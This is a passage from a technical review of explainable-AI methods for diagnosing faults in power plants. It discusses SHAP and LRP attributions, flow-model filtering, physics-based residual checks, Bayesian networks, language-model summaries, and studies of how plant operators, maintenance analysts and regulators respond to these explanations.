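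These rules can find a cause without any neural network. In *Intelligent Alarm Analysis for Fault Diagnosis and Management in Nuclear Power Plants*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with two connected water tanks. Cold water flows from tank 1 through a valve into tank 2, where a heater warms it for the users. The level in tank 1 is high, the level in tank 2 is low, and the water in tank 2 is too hot. High demand would explain the low level in tank 2 but not the high level in tank 1. A low flow between the tanks would explain all three symptoms, so the most likely single fault is a blocked inlet or a partly closed valve. Nobody had measured that flow, so SHAP could only have divided the credit among the available readings.

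Shin and colleagues' flow model covers three mass flows and three energy flows. For each of the 15 events, they chose a function and a state to represent the fault. For example, a letdown line leak is represented as low transport of water from the cold leg to the letdown heat exchanger. The software then applies the rules repeatedly to produce a consequence tree, in which each branch is a path along which the disturbance could spread.

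When the network makes a diagnosis, the software opens the tree for that event. It gives each component the highest score of any of its signals, adds up the component scores along each branch and displays only the branch with the highest total. Suppose the scores for a tube leak are as follows:

| Component | Score | Branch 1 | Branch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generator | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Essential service water | 0.8 | – | – |
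| Low-pressure feedwater heater | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Pressurizer | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Main steam | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **2.8** | **1.8** | **1.1** |

The display would show the steam generator, the feedwater heater and the pressurizer. It would hide the essential service water system, even though that system has the second-highest score.

The rule also favours some components for reasons unrelated to the fault. The feedwater heaters' extraction and drain lines have 48 signals, while the residual heat removal system has three, so the lines have many more chances of containing a high score. Long branches also have an advantage because no score is negative, so an extra component never lowers the total. A branch of eight components scoring 0.2 each totals 1.6 and beats a branch of two components scoring 0.9 and 0.6, which totals 1.5.

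### What the deletion test showed

The team trained and validated the network on 425 simulated scenarios, each 60 seconds long, and tested it on 315 new ones, where it was 99.98% accurate. They arranged the signals by component to make the explanations clearer. This did not improve accuracy, since a version that received the signals in random order reached 99.99%.

The team checked the explanations with a deletion test, replacing up to ten signals with their values at the same moment in normal operation. These values are more realistic than the zeros used in KAERI's test. The result is the area under the performance curve over ten steps. An area of 10 would mean the replacements had no effect, and a lower area indicates a better explanation.

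| Arrangement of signals | Explanation method | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Image, by component | LRP | 9.38 |
| Image, by component | Grad-CAM | 9.60 |
| Image, by component | Saliency map (gradients) | 9.96 |
| Single row, by component | LRP | 9.43 |
| Single row, random order | LRP | 9.69 |

LRP did best of the three methods, but the output hardly fell. An area of 9.38 means performance averaged about 94% of its maximum during the test. If it declined steadily, it was still at about 88% after the team replaced all ten signals. The other 381 signals evidently contain enough evidence for most diagnoses. That is good for reliability, but it means a display with three components cannot show everything the diagnosis depends on. Shin and colleagues do not report the effect of replacing ten signals at random, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance the rankings are.

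The difference between 9.38 and 9.69 does not establish their claim that arranging the signals by component produces more faithful explanations, because the two figures come from different networks. A network that spreads its evidence over more signals will lose less when ten of them are removed, even if its explanation is perfect.

The test also used the raw LRP ranking, before the flow model had removed anything. To test what the operator sees, the team could reset all the signals of the displayed components to normal, count how often the diagnosis changes, and repeat this for the hidden components.

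### The steam generator tube leak

Shin and colleagues describe three cases in detail. The table compares the leading components before and after the filter.

| Event | Leading components in the LRP scores | Leading components on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube leak | Essential service water, steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater | Steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater, pressurizer |
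| Loss of seal water to a coolant pump | Reactor, coolant pump, moisture and reheat steam | Reactor, coolant pump, volume control tank |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, essential service water | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, circulating water |

In the tube leak, the filter removed the essential service water system, a cooling system with no obvious part in a leak from the primary to the secondary side. The pressurizer took its place, which is an improvement for the operator because the entry conditions for this event include the pressurizer. They don't include the feedwater heater, but it stayed on the display because the flow model connects it to the steam generator. Shin and colleagues regard the heater's rising temperature as a useful clue that the procedures do not mention.

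The new list describes the network less well than the old one. The essential service water system has only six of the 391 signals, yet it was among the leading components for two very different events, the tube leak and the loss of condenser vacuum. The network may be responding to a real but indirect effect. It may also have learned a pattern in the simulations that a real plant would not reproduce, in which case its 99.98% accuracy would not carry over. An engineer could investigate by setting those six signals to their normal values and running the network again, but someone who saw only the filtered display would have no reason to try.

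Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the system "may be relevant to the model's diagnosis" but say it could interfere with the operators' reasoning. They want to help operators reach their own diagnosis, as alarms and listed symptoms do, and they consider one consistent physical path more useful for this than a complete list. Operators also have plenty of other information to take in. These are reasonable arguments for a control-room display, although the team has not yet tested the display with operators. The arguments don't apply to the engineers who have to decide whether the network is fit for use, because those engineers need the unfiltered scores.

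Li and Groth (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, see flow models as a promising way to give a network's evidence physical meaning. But they distinguish plausible explanations from valid ones, which must be faithful to the network, physically meaningful, and relevant to the operator. By this standard, the filter makes the explanation more physically meaningful but less faithful.

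### When the diagnosis is wrong

The filter is most dangerous when the network's diagnosis is wrong, because the software uses that diagnosis to select the consequence tree. If the charging line breaks and the network diagnoses a letdown leak, the software opens the tree for a letdown leak and hides every component that is not on the chosen branch. The hidden components are the ones most likely to reveal the error. Charging and letdown both affect the pressurizer and the volume control tank, so enough components would probably remain to form a convincing path.

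Such errors were very rare in the team's tests, but the simulated signals were clean. In *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI*, Shin and Lee (2024) used the same simulator, the same 15 events and a similar network, but added 5% random noise to the test data. The network was only 85.76% accurate and made 5,755 wrong diagnoses.

Shin and Lee used the LRP scores to catch these errors. They assumed that the scores follow much the same pattern each time the network diagnoses a given event correctly, but not when it is wrong. They trained a second classifier, LightGBM, to recognise the usual pattern for each event, using the scores for the network's second choice as examples of bad patterns. The counts of correct diagnoses below are calculated from their percentages.

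| | Accepted | Flagged as untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | about 33,600 | about 1,100 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 687 | 5,068 |

The check caught 88% of the errors and rejected 3% of the correct diagnoses. The error rate was 14.2% among all diagnoses and 2.0% among those the check accepted. A later version caught about 80% of the errors, according to *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI* (Shin, Bae and Lee, 2025).

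This use of attribution is more convincing than most because Shin and Lee measured it against known errors. However, they did not compare it with the simpler method of rejecting low-probability diagnoses. They also tested only events on the network's list, so their result does not show whether the check would catch an unfamiliar event.

The check works only on unfiltered scores, because filtering removes the components that do not fit, which are the warning sign. A combined system could run the check before filtering and withhold the flow path whenever it flags a diagnosis. The display could show what the filter removed, for example in a note below the map that essential service water scored highly but is not on the path. It could also give the displayed components' share of the total score. In the example above, this share is 1.8 out of 2.8, or 64%, and a much lower share would be a reason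 for doubt.

The software could also draw the best path for the network's second-ranked diagnosis, so that the crew could compare two explanations of the same readings. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a newer interface from the same university that already lists alternative diagnoses with their confidence levels.

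### PRO-AID: starting from the physics

A plant model good enough to correct a network's explanation may also be good enough to make the diagnosis. PRO-AID, a program from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses a plant model to diagnose faults. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes how it combines equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy into relations that the sensor readings must satisfy when nothing is wrong. A relation's residual is the difference between its two sides. A residual clearly different from zero means at least one of the sensors or components involved is faulty.

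In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat the hot stream loses must equal the heat the cold stream gains. Suppose both streams have the same flow, the hot one cools from 300 to 200 °C, and the cold one warms from 180 to 280 °C. Both changes are 100 degrees, so the residual is zero. If the thermometer at the hot outlet reads 10 degrees too high, the hot stream appears to lose only 90 degrees and the residual becomes −10. This relation alone cannot show which of the four thermometers is wrong, or whether heat is escaping.

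PRO-AID resolves the ambiguity with virtual sensors, which are values calculated from other readings through the same physical laws. It repeats the comparison, replacing one thermometer's reading at a time with a calculated value. Argonne's team tried this on a liquid sodium loop, where operators added 10 °C to the reading of thermocouple TC 117 at the hot outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five of the residuals had become significant.

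| Thermocouple replaced by a calculated value | Relation violated? |
|---|---|
| None (two relations) | yes |
| TC 114 | yes |
| TC 116 | yes |
| TC 119 | yes |
| TC 117 | no |

Dave and colleagues do not list the inputs of the relation that held, but its place in the series implies that it was the one without TC 117's reading. The equations balance only when the program leaves out that thermocouple, so TC 117 must be at fault. This pattern of violated and intact relations is the fault's signature. The one-minute delay came from a statistical test that keeps ordinary noise from triggering a residual.

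The explanation here is the reasoning that produced the diagnosis, so its faithfulness doesn't need a separate check. The method also avoids some of the confusion between causes and symptoms. During a small coolant leak, the charging pump works harder but still matches its own equation. The mass balance of the primary system, however, fails, which points to lost water. Argonne National Laboratory describes the diagnosis as immune to disturbances that spread from the original fault, because the program treats the plant as one connected system.

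### Putting the findings into words

Dave and colleagues added OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to explain PRO-AID's findings. Because such models can invent facts, a separate program gives GPT-4 the latest results and a description of the sensors, the possible faults and the relations between them. The operator can ask for the diagnosis, request an analysis of one sensor's data or type any question. In the sodium test, GPT-4 correctly reported a fault in TC 117 and listed the violated relations and the sensors involved in each.

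GPT-4's other answers were less reliable. When asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, it answered that they would have produced different signatures, and listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9. The fault in TC 117 was F6, so the list omitted F5, and an operator could not tell whether the evidence excluded it. When asked about TC 119, a healthy thermocouple, GPT-4 wrote that the readings were becoming less consistent over time, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. This conclusion was correct but did not follow from the description. Dave and colleagues report one injected fault and a few sample answers, and do not count how often the wording matched PRO-AID's results. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

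An autoencoder needs only recordings of normal operation, while PRO-AID needs a piping and instrumentation diagram, a physical model of every type of component and enough sensors to set up the relations. Engineers also have to fit the component models to plant data. In the sodium loop, no instrument directly measured the sodium's temperature at the heat exchanger, so the team had to build its relations around thermocouples on the outside of the pipes. Argonne has since automated much of this work. It says the program now assembles the model from the diagram and calibrates it during operation. The program requires no list of candidate faults, and Argonne has applied it to data from two US utilities.

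### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network needs less physics but more judgement. It consists of variables, such as a fault and its symptoms, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. When readings arrive, the software updates the probability of each fault with Bayes' rule, by which

P(fault | symptoms) is proportional to P(fault) × P(symptoms | fault)

Suppose that a small break in the hot leg and a leak in the volume control tank are the only possible faults and are equally likely beforehand. A low pressurizer level occurs in 90% of the breaks and 30% of the tank leaks, so given a low level, the probability of a break is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the containment readings also stay normal, which happens in 20% of breaks and 95% of tank leaks, the probability of a break drops to (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95), or 39%. An operator can follow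 each step and see that a missing symptom changed the diagnosis. Shin and colleagues' display leaves out evidence from missing symptoms.

*Fault Diagnosis for Key Nuclear Power Plant Systems and Equipment* (2026) describes how to build such a network from existing plant documents. Engineers collect failure modes and their effects from reports and logs, arrange them as fault trees, and convert the trees into a graph of causes and effects, which becomes the Bayesian network. Data then supply or refine the probabilities. In one table, pressurizer pressure is low in 52% of cases when the pressurizer level is low. Experts remove connections that make no physical sense. In tests on simulated faults of three severities, including a small hot leg break and a volume control tank leak, the method was more accurate and more consistent than an LSTM network and a support vector machine.

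The probabilities in a Bayesian network are its weak point. If every variable can be low, normal or high, a symptom with four causes needs probabilities for 81 combinations of the causes' states, and most plants' records will contain few examples of any one combination. Zhao, Wang and Golay also emphasise the shortage of data in *Bayesian Network–Based Fault Diagnostic System for Nuclear Power Plant Assets*. Their method accepts expert judgement alongside operating records, and they demonstrate it on a pump and an electric motor, which are much simpler than a whole plant.

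The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so for feedback such as that between pressurizer level and charging flow, engineers must separate the readings by time or leave out one direction of influence. If a fault is missing from the network, the network will divide the probability among the faults it does contain, as a neural diagnosis model would.

### Language models and autoencoder alarms

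A language model can also put an autoencoder's alarm into words without a model of the plant. *Proactive Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Plants Using Deep Autoencoders* (Baduwal, 2025) uses data from the PCTRAN simulator and has a language model suggest possible accident types from the five signals with the largest reconstruction errors. These suggestions would inherit the errors of the ranking. In the earlier example of three thermometers, the two healthy ones had the largest errors, so a language model would receive them as the main evidence and could write a fluent account of a fault in either. PRO-AID gives its language model the relations that failed and the sensors in each. A list of reconstruction errors doesn't show how the signals are related, so the language model has to supply those relations from its general knowledge, and the operator cannot check them against anything the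 autoencoder calculated.

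## What operators, maintenance staff and regulators get from the explanations (2022 to 2026)

People who design explanation displays for power plants hope for up to four benefits: a faster diagnosis, a check on the model, trust that matches the model's reliability, and less work for the crew. These benefits can conflict, because a list of signals that quickly convinces the crew saves time, but a convinced crew checks less. Each benefit needs its own measurement. Researchers can time how long people take to reach the correct diagnosis and count how many of the model's errors they catch. Trust matches reliability when people accept the model's correct outputs and reject the wrong ones. Researchers can measure workload with a questionnaire or a second task that competes for attention.

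No published test appears to have compared reactor operators' diagnostic accuracy with and without attributions. In most nuclear studies, researchers have instead asked people what they think of a display.

### Better decisions on average can hide worse ones

*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* reports a comparison of this kind outside that setting, in which 30 people diagnosed anomalies with the help of an AI agent. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session in which the agent explained its recommendations and one in which it did not. The researchers measured performance by the number of correct diagnoses and the time taken. Participants performed better with explanations and reported more trust and confidence and a better awareness of the situation.

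This supports the hope for better and faster diagnosis, though 30 people divided among three levels of accuracy is a small sample. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because people who work with an inaccurate agent ought to trust it less once they understand it. An overall improvement can also hide harm in the cases where the model is wrong. Suppose that a model makes 100 diagnoses, of which 90 are correct:

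| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses that the crew accepts | 72 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
| Wrong diagnoses that the crew rejects | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Good decisions in total | 79 | 88 |

The total rises by nine, but the crew now follows a wrong diagnosis six times instead of three. In a reactor, those cases may matter most, because in each one the crew turns to the wrong procedure.

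Experiments on other tasks show that this can happen. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than with just the system's answer and its confidence.

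Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people ignore an explanation when checking it takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot.

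A SHAP list is probably harder to check than a highlighted path through a maze. Anyone can see when the path runs through a wall, but an operator has to redo much of the diagnosis to judge whether a high score for feedwater flow supports a tube leak.

### Fouled condensers at the Salem plant

Idaho National Laboratory has done the most detailed work with plant staff, and mostly encountered too little trust rather than too much. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) examines the circulating water system at the Salem plant in New Jersey. The system pumps river water through the condenser to remove the heat left in the turbine's steam. Grass and debris from the river collect in the waterboxes, where water enters the condenser tubes. This fouling blocks tubes, reduces the flow and lowers the plant's electricity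 output.

In a typical case, the data for one pump began to drift upwards on 23 July 2018. The motor current rose from 231 to 245 amps, and the temperature difference between the incoming and outgoing water rose from 14 to 16 °F. Staff cleaned the waterbox on 25 August, and the unit's output rose by 30 to 40 megawatts.

The team had hourly records from 2009 to January 2021. They trained three kinds of classifier to tell a fouled waterbox from a healthy one, using the water temperature difference, the motor current and three motor temperatures. One classifier, XGBoost, learned from all the pumps but one and was right about 89.3% of the 1,566 records from the remaining pump. The team then used SHAP and LIME to find out what the classifiers relied on. These are the average scores for another of them, a random forest:

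| Signal | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Water temperature difference | 0.219 | 0.276 |
| Outboard bearing temperature | 0.079 | 0.072 |
| Motor current | 0.062 | 0.122 |
| Inboard bearing temperature | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Stator temperature | 0.007 | 0.011 |

Both methods rank the water temperature difference first, but they rank different features second. Plant engineers regard motor current as one of the main symptoms of fouling. It is hard for a classifier to use because fouling usually raises the current but sometimes lowers it, and the current also varies with river temperature.

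The outboard bearing temperature mainly follows the weather. In one record that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the random forest treated a low bearing temperature as evidence of fouling, possibly because fouling is more frequent in winter. The model may therefore have used the bearing temperature as a proxy for the season. Its accuracy on the test records did not reveal this. Accuracy was about 80.1% with the water temperature difference and motor current alone, and adding the bearing temperature raised it to 85.5%. Such a shortcut improves accuracy on average but misleads when fouling occurs in summer, as in July 2018. The attributions gave engineers a specific suspicion about the model that they could test. The team suggests doing so by adding the air temperature as an input.

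The team also ran something close to a deletion test on one fouled record. The XGBoost model put the probability of fouling at 94%. This fell to 68% when they withheld the water temperature difference and to 82% when they withheld the motor current, which fits the higher SHAP score of the temperature difference. Retraining the model without a signal gave a different result. The F1 score on test data was 0.88 without the temperature difference, 0.89 without the motor current and 0.82 without the outboard bearing temperature. The trained model depended most on the temperature difference, but a new model could largely make up for its absence. Engineers need the withholding results to decide which sensor to repair first, and the retraining results to choose sensors for a new system.

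### Two analysts who preferred to wait

Agarwal and colleagues then showed the results to two analysts whose job is to spot equipment problems and recommend maintenance. One screen showed the state of one pump, the model's diagnosis (healthy or fouled), its confidence, the main readings, a ranking of the signals by importance and the loss of output. Each analyst worked through six scenarios, which combined the two diagnoses with low, medium and high confidence, thinking aloud and deciding each time whether to recommend cleaning or wait for more information.

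The analysts chose to delay in 11 of the 12 decisions. The researchers had expected them to act in the four decisions where the model reported fouling with medium or high confidence. Only one analyst acted, in the high-confidence case.

The ranking of signals was one reason for the delays. The analysts grew more sceptical when bearing or stator temperatures ranked high, because they did not consider these readings useful for diagnosing fouling. They had a point about the outboard bearing, since the team's own analysis had linked its temperature to the season. In that case the explanation was useful because it lowered trust for a good reason. But the analysts were comparing the model's reasoning with their own, and they told the researchers that they would trust the model more if it made decisions the way they did. By that standard, they would also reject a correct diagnosis based on evidence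 that nobody had noticed before.

The other reason was that the analysts could not check the verdict quickly. They asked for trends over time, and for the expected motor current beside the actual one. Technical limits kept trends off the screen, so some of the delays may reflect missing data rather than distrust of the model. The trial had two participants and did not test a screen without explanations, so it cannot separate these causes. It also provides no evidence of time savings. Agarwal and colleagues warn that staff who cannot rely on a model will treat it as one more item to verify, and may take longer than before.

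They trace this caution to the safety culture of nuclear plants, where staff confirm a reading from several sources before acting on it. They also cite research in which a single error reduced people's trust in automation more than it should have. Explaining why the system failed can reduce this loss of trust. Staff at the same plant can therefore trust the model too much or too little, depending on whether it has recently been wrong.

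### From a test screen to a maintenance tool

Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, rebuilt the screen around the principle "trust but verify". The user sees the diagnosis and its confidence, and can call up SHAP or LIME scores. Other panels plot two signals on one chart, show a signal's 24-hour forecast, and show where its current value falls among past readings.

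The software also warns when the readings are unlike the training data, because a model's stated confidence does not show this. The team tested several models on unusual plant data and checked how often each model's 95% interval contained the true value. A random forest's intervals contained it for 43% of the unusual records closest to the training data and 4% of the most distant ones. A user who saw only the narrow intervals would have put the most trust in the forest's least reliable predictions, and SHAP scores would not have warned them.

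At a conference on nuclear instrumentation in 2023, the team showed a simplified version to 32 people and asked for their views:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app gives enough information to trust its recommendation | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| The chart of important signals makes me more comfortable with it | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| I could decide without fully understanding the algorithm | 11 | 12 | 9 |
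| I would trust the model over my own conclusion | 7 | 16 | 9 |

The conference audience was much more willing to trust the model than the two analysts had been, but it probably included few of the intended users, and their answers had no consequences. People who found the information sufficient also tended to be comfortable without understanding the algorithm (a correlation of 0.60). This may be reasonable, since people use many machines without understanding them, or it may be the start of over-reliance. Asking for opinions cannot show which it is, but including a few deliberately wrong diagnoses among the examples could have.

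A year later, Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, described a version called VIPER, in which three models vote on the diagnosis. In one of four test cases, the waterbox was fouled, but two of the models missed it and outvoted the third. The water temperature difference ranked as the most important signal for all three models, so the charts gave an engineer little help in telling the correct diagnosis from the wrong ones, and the disagreement between the models was the more useful warning.

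The team also trained an autoencoder on healthy data and set its threshold at the highest error in those data. It detected fouling with moderate success but missed every instance of a fault in a pump's diffuser, the part that guides the water leaving the pump, so there was no alarm for an attribution method to explain.

VIPER includes language models that describe the charts for users who find them hard to read. One model's description correctly identified the signal that contributed most to a "healthy" diagnosis. But it expanded DT, the abbreviation for the temperature difference, as "Digital Thermometer", and it named two different signals as the strongest evidence against the diagnosis. Newcomers, who most need the description, might miss errors that a maintenance engineer would notice.

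After plant employees saw a demonstration of two to five minutes, the team asked them what was missing. The most common answer was "nothing". Three of the 23 comments asked for a comparison with normal values, and two asked for an estimate of the time to failure. The team proposed two further experiments. One would compare decisions made with and without the model's diagnosis. The other would compare people's trust when they see the diagnosis alone, with the signals, or with both the signals and the explanation. This second experiment would isolate the explanation's effect on trust, but would not measure its effect on accuracy.

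Workload has received even less attention. In 2024 Walker and colleagues collected ratings of workload and situation awareness from experts who tried VIPER. Such ratings show the effect of explanations only if people also rate a version without them. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* reports an experiment on a simulated nuclear plant that measured workload and trust, but it varied the degree of automation, not the explanations. Researchers could use a similar design to test a SHAP display.

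### Days to decide, or minutes

The fouling of July 2018 lasted about a month before staff cleaned the waterbox, which is enough time for an engineer to treat an attribution as a hypothesis and test it. If the bearing temperature ranks high, the engineer can compare it with the same week in earlier years or run the model again without it. Staff can also measure the pressure at the pump inlet, another symptom of fouling, which Salem's staff measured by hand. A false lead results in an unnecessary inspection, and the plant loses some electricity output while staff wait.

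A control-room crew may have no time to use an explanation. In the Asherah reactor simulations, the protection system shut the plant down between 3 and 54 seconds after the fault. Even in a slower event, the crew has to acknowledge alarms and find the right procedure. It can use an attribution to decide where to look first, but it can't investigate whether the attribution is correct. The crew therefore needs the ranking to be right the first time, whereas a ranking that is right two times out of three could still save a maintenance engineer a lot of searching.

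The time available to respond matters more than the reader's job title. A small coolant leak that the charging pumps can keep up with may give a crew hours, while a failing pump bearing may give a maintenance engineer very little time. Designers could display the attributions prominently during slow disturbances and show only alarms and procedures during fast ones.

### What coal plant operators found helpful

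The most direct evidence from control-room staff comes from a coal plant. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, worked with the German generator LEAG at Boxberg, one of Europe's largest power plants. They trained an autoencoder on data from a 900-megawatt unit, where a team of four or five operators works shifts of 8 to 12 hours. Their dashboard marks anomalies on a timeline and explains each one in several ways:

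- Similar cases: the software groups anomalies whose errors are spread over the signals in the same way, so an operator can look up what caused an earlier one.
- Signal contributions: a ring chart shows each signal's share of the reconstruction error.
- Actual and expected trends: the signal's recorded path appears beside the path that the autoencoder rebuilt.
- Related alarms: the operator sees how many alarms occurred during the anomaly, with their texts.
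- A written summary: fixed sentences turn the figures into words, for example by calling a score "very high".

In September 2023, the team interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each during their training at a simulator centre. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. They rated each element from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful). All five gave the signal contributions the highest rating, because these would show where to send a field operator. Most also gave the top rating to the comparison of trends, which takes many manual steps in the present control system. The team had doubted that repeating the alarms would add anything, but the operators valued having the relevant ones in one place. The operators did not rate the written summary, which the team added after the interviews in response to a suggestion.

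The ring chart shows plain reconstruction errors rather than SHAP values, so these ratings are not evidence that operators want SHAP. Reconstruction errors can be larger for healthy instruments than for the broken one, as in the earlier thermometer example. The trend chart has the same weakness because it plots the rebuilt values. A field operator who followed either chart could go to the wrong instrument first. The operators rated how helpful the charts seemed, but the interviews did not test whether operators found the cause of known faults. The dashboard had run only on exported data, not in a live plant.

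All five agreed that the software should alert them but never act by itself. They had more doubts about the buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly, which would help the developers retrain the model. They pointed out that someone who habitually rejects anomalies could train the software to stop reporting real faults. Poor explanations could have the same effect, because if operators reject true alarms when the top signal makes no sense to them, retraining on those rejections would make the detector worse.

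### A display that offers more than one diagnosis

Most of the displays described so far explain a single answer, but the design Cho and Lee presented in July 2026 lets the operator open a list of rival diagnoses. They began with the mistakes crews can make at each stage of an abnormal event, such as missing an alarm, believing a faulty sensor, confusing two causes or misjudging the time available. They then matched each mistake with information that could prevent it.

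The most probable event appears in a yellow panel with the number of its abnormal operating procedure. Selecting it brings up the other candidates with their confidence levels, and choosing one updates the rest of the screen. A second panel gives the time left before the reactor trips, with a colour showing the level of risk. A third is a diagram of the plant, in which red, orange and yellow mark the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. A fourth lists the procedure's entry conditions as true or false, and shows a signal check when an instrument seems to be faulty. A shared area shows the readings and trends behind whatever the operator selects.

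Cho and Lee provide the contributions on request and keep the leading diagnosis and the entry conditions always available. This arrangement makes sense given the evidence on over-reliance. The entry conditions come from the plant's procedures, not from the neural network, so they can contradict its diagnosis. If the network diagnoses a tube leak and the table shows that two of its entry conditions are false, the operator can see within seconds a reason to doubt the diagnosis. The contributions come from the same model as the diagnosis and will usually seem to support it.

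The list of candidates also addresses a weakness of the plant-map display from the same university, which shows only the path that fits the chosen event. But operators have to ask for the alternatives, and many may not do so under pressure. The signal check has a similar problem because it appears only when it finds a fault. When nothing appears, operators can't tell whether all the instruments are sound or the check has missed a bad one.

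The design has not been tested with users. Cho and Lee plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure operators' situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. To show what the contributions add, the trial would need a version of the display without them and some scenarios in which the leading diagnosis is wrong.

The display could also show how much to trust the leading diagnosis. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee propose giving operators the result of the misdiagnosis check described earlier. The software would then do the checking that a busy crew can't. Crews might come to rely on that result as well, so it would need the same kind of trial.

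### Regulators and present use

An explanation gives regulators only part of the information they need because it does not show how often a network fails. Agarwal and colleagues cite an NRC document on licensing advanced reactors that requires applicants to compensate for the uncertainties of novel designs. Test results, limits on where the model may operate and independent safeguards would do more to meet such a requirement than SHAP charts. The charts could still help an applicant find faults in a model before the regulator does, as the bearing temperatures did at Salem.

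The NRC reviews how well control-room equipment suits the people who use it, but in 2024 Walker and colleagues described the implications for AI as still in development. In its AI plan for 2023 to 2027, the agency expects the industry to use more AI and emphasises systematic review of the tools, according to Cho and Lee. In its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, the NRC sets goals for its own staff, such as adopting AI faster. The transparency it promises there concerns its regulatory processes, not the reasons behind a model's output.

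In joint considerations on AI published in 2024, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators linked the care a system requires to its autonomy and the consequences of a failure. The consultancy ScottMadden similarly argues that plant owners should not need the same controls for a document-search assistant as for software that influences an engineering decision. On this view, an attribution shown to a maintenance engineer needs less supporting evidence than the same attribution shown to a crew choosing an emergency procedure.

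The published work on SHAP and related methods describes prototypes on simulators, recorded plant data or a research reactor, not displays in regular use in a power plant's control room, though a plant may use one without publishing anything about it. *AI finds a place in nuclear O&M*, an older Reuters Events article, reports experts' view that AI in the control room was "neither ready nor desirable" and that the industry should start where the economic gain was clear.

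*Nuclear's Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*, an article by the consultancy Verdantix, reports that AI flagged miscalibrated sensors at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania before they caused costly reductions in power. The plant's owner, Constellation, is extending the pilot to its other plants and expects to save $80 million over three years. Engineers first used autoassociative networks for this kind of calibration work in the 1990s. The article does not mention attributions.

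NIVA, the AI assistant that the US fleet adopted in 2026, instead has one part that answers questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and another that searches records of past operating experience (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). Austin (2026), of the Electric Power Research Institute, lists the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as the sponsor of the industry's AI platform and Atomic Canyon as its developer. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NIVA's assistants went through a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation, which has 21 reactors.

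These two assistants search documents and do not diagnose a plant from its live signals, so there is no alarm for SHAP to attribute to sensors. Users can check an answer by reading the document it came from, which is far easier than checking a SHAP score. A third assistant, for troubleshooting, is in development, with a pilot planned for late 2026. If it suggests causes for equipment faults, engineers will have to check its answers against the condition of the equipment as well as the source document.
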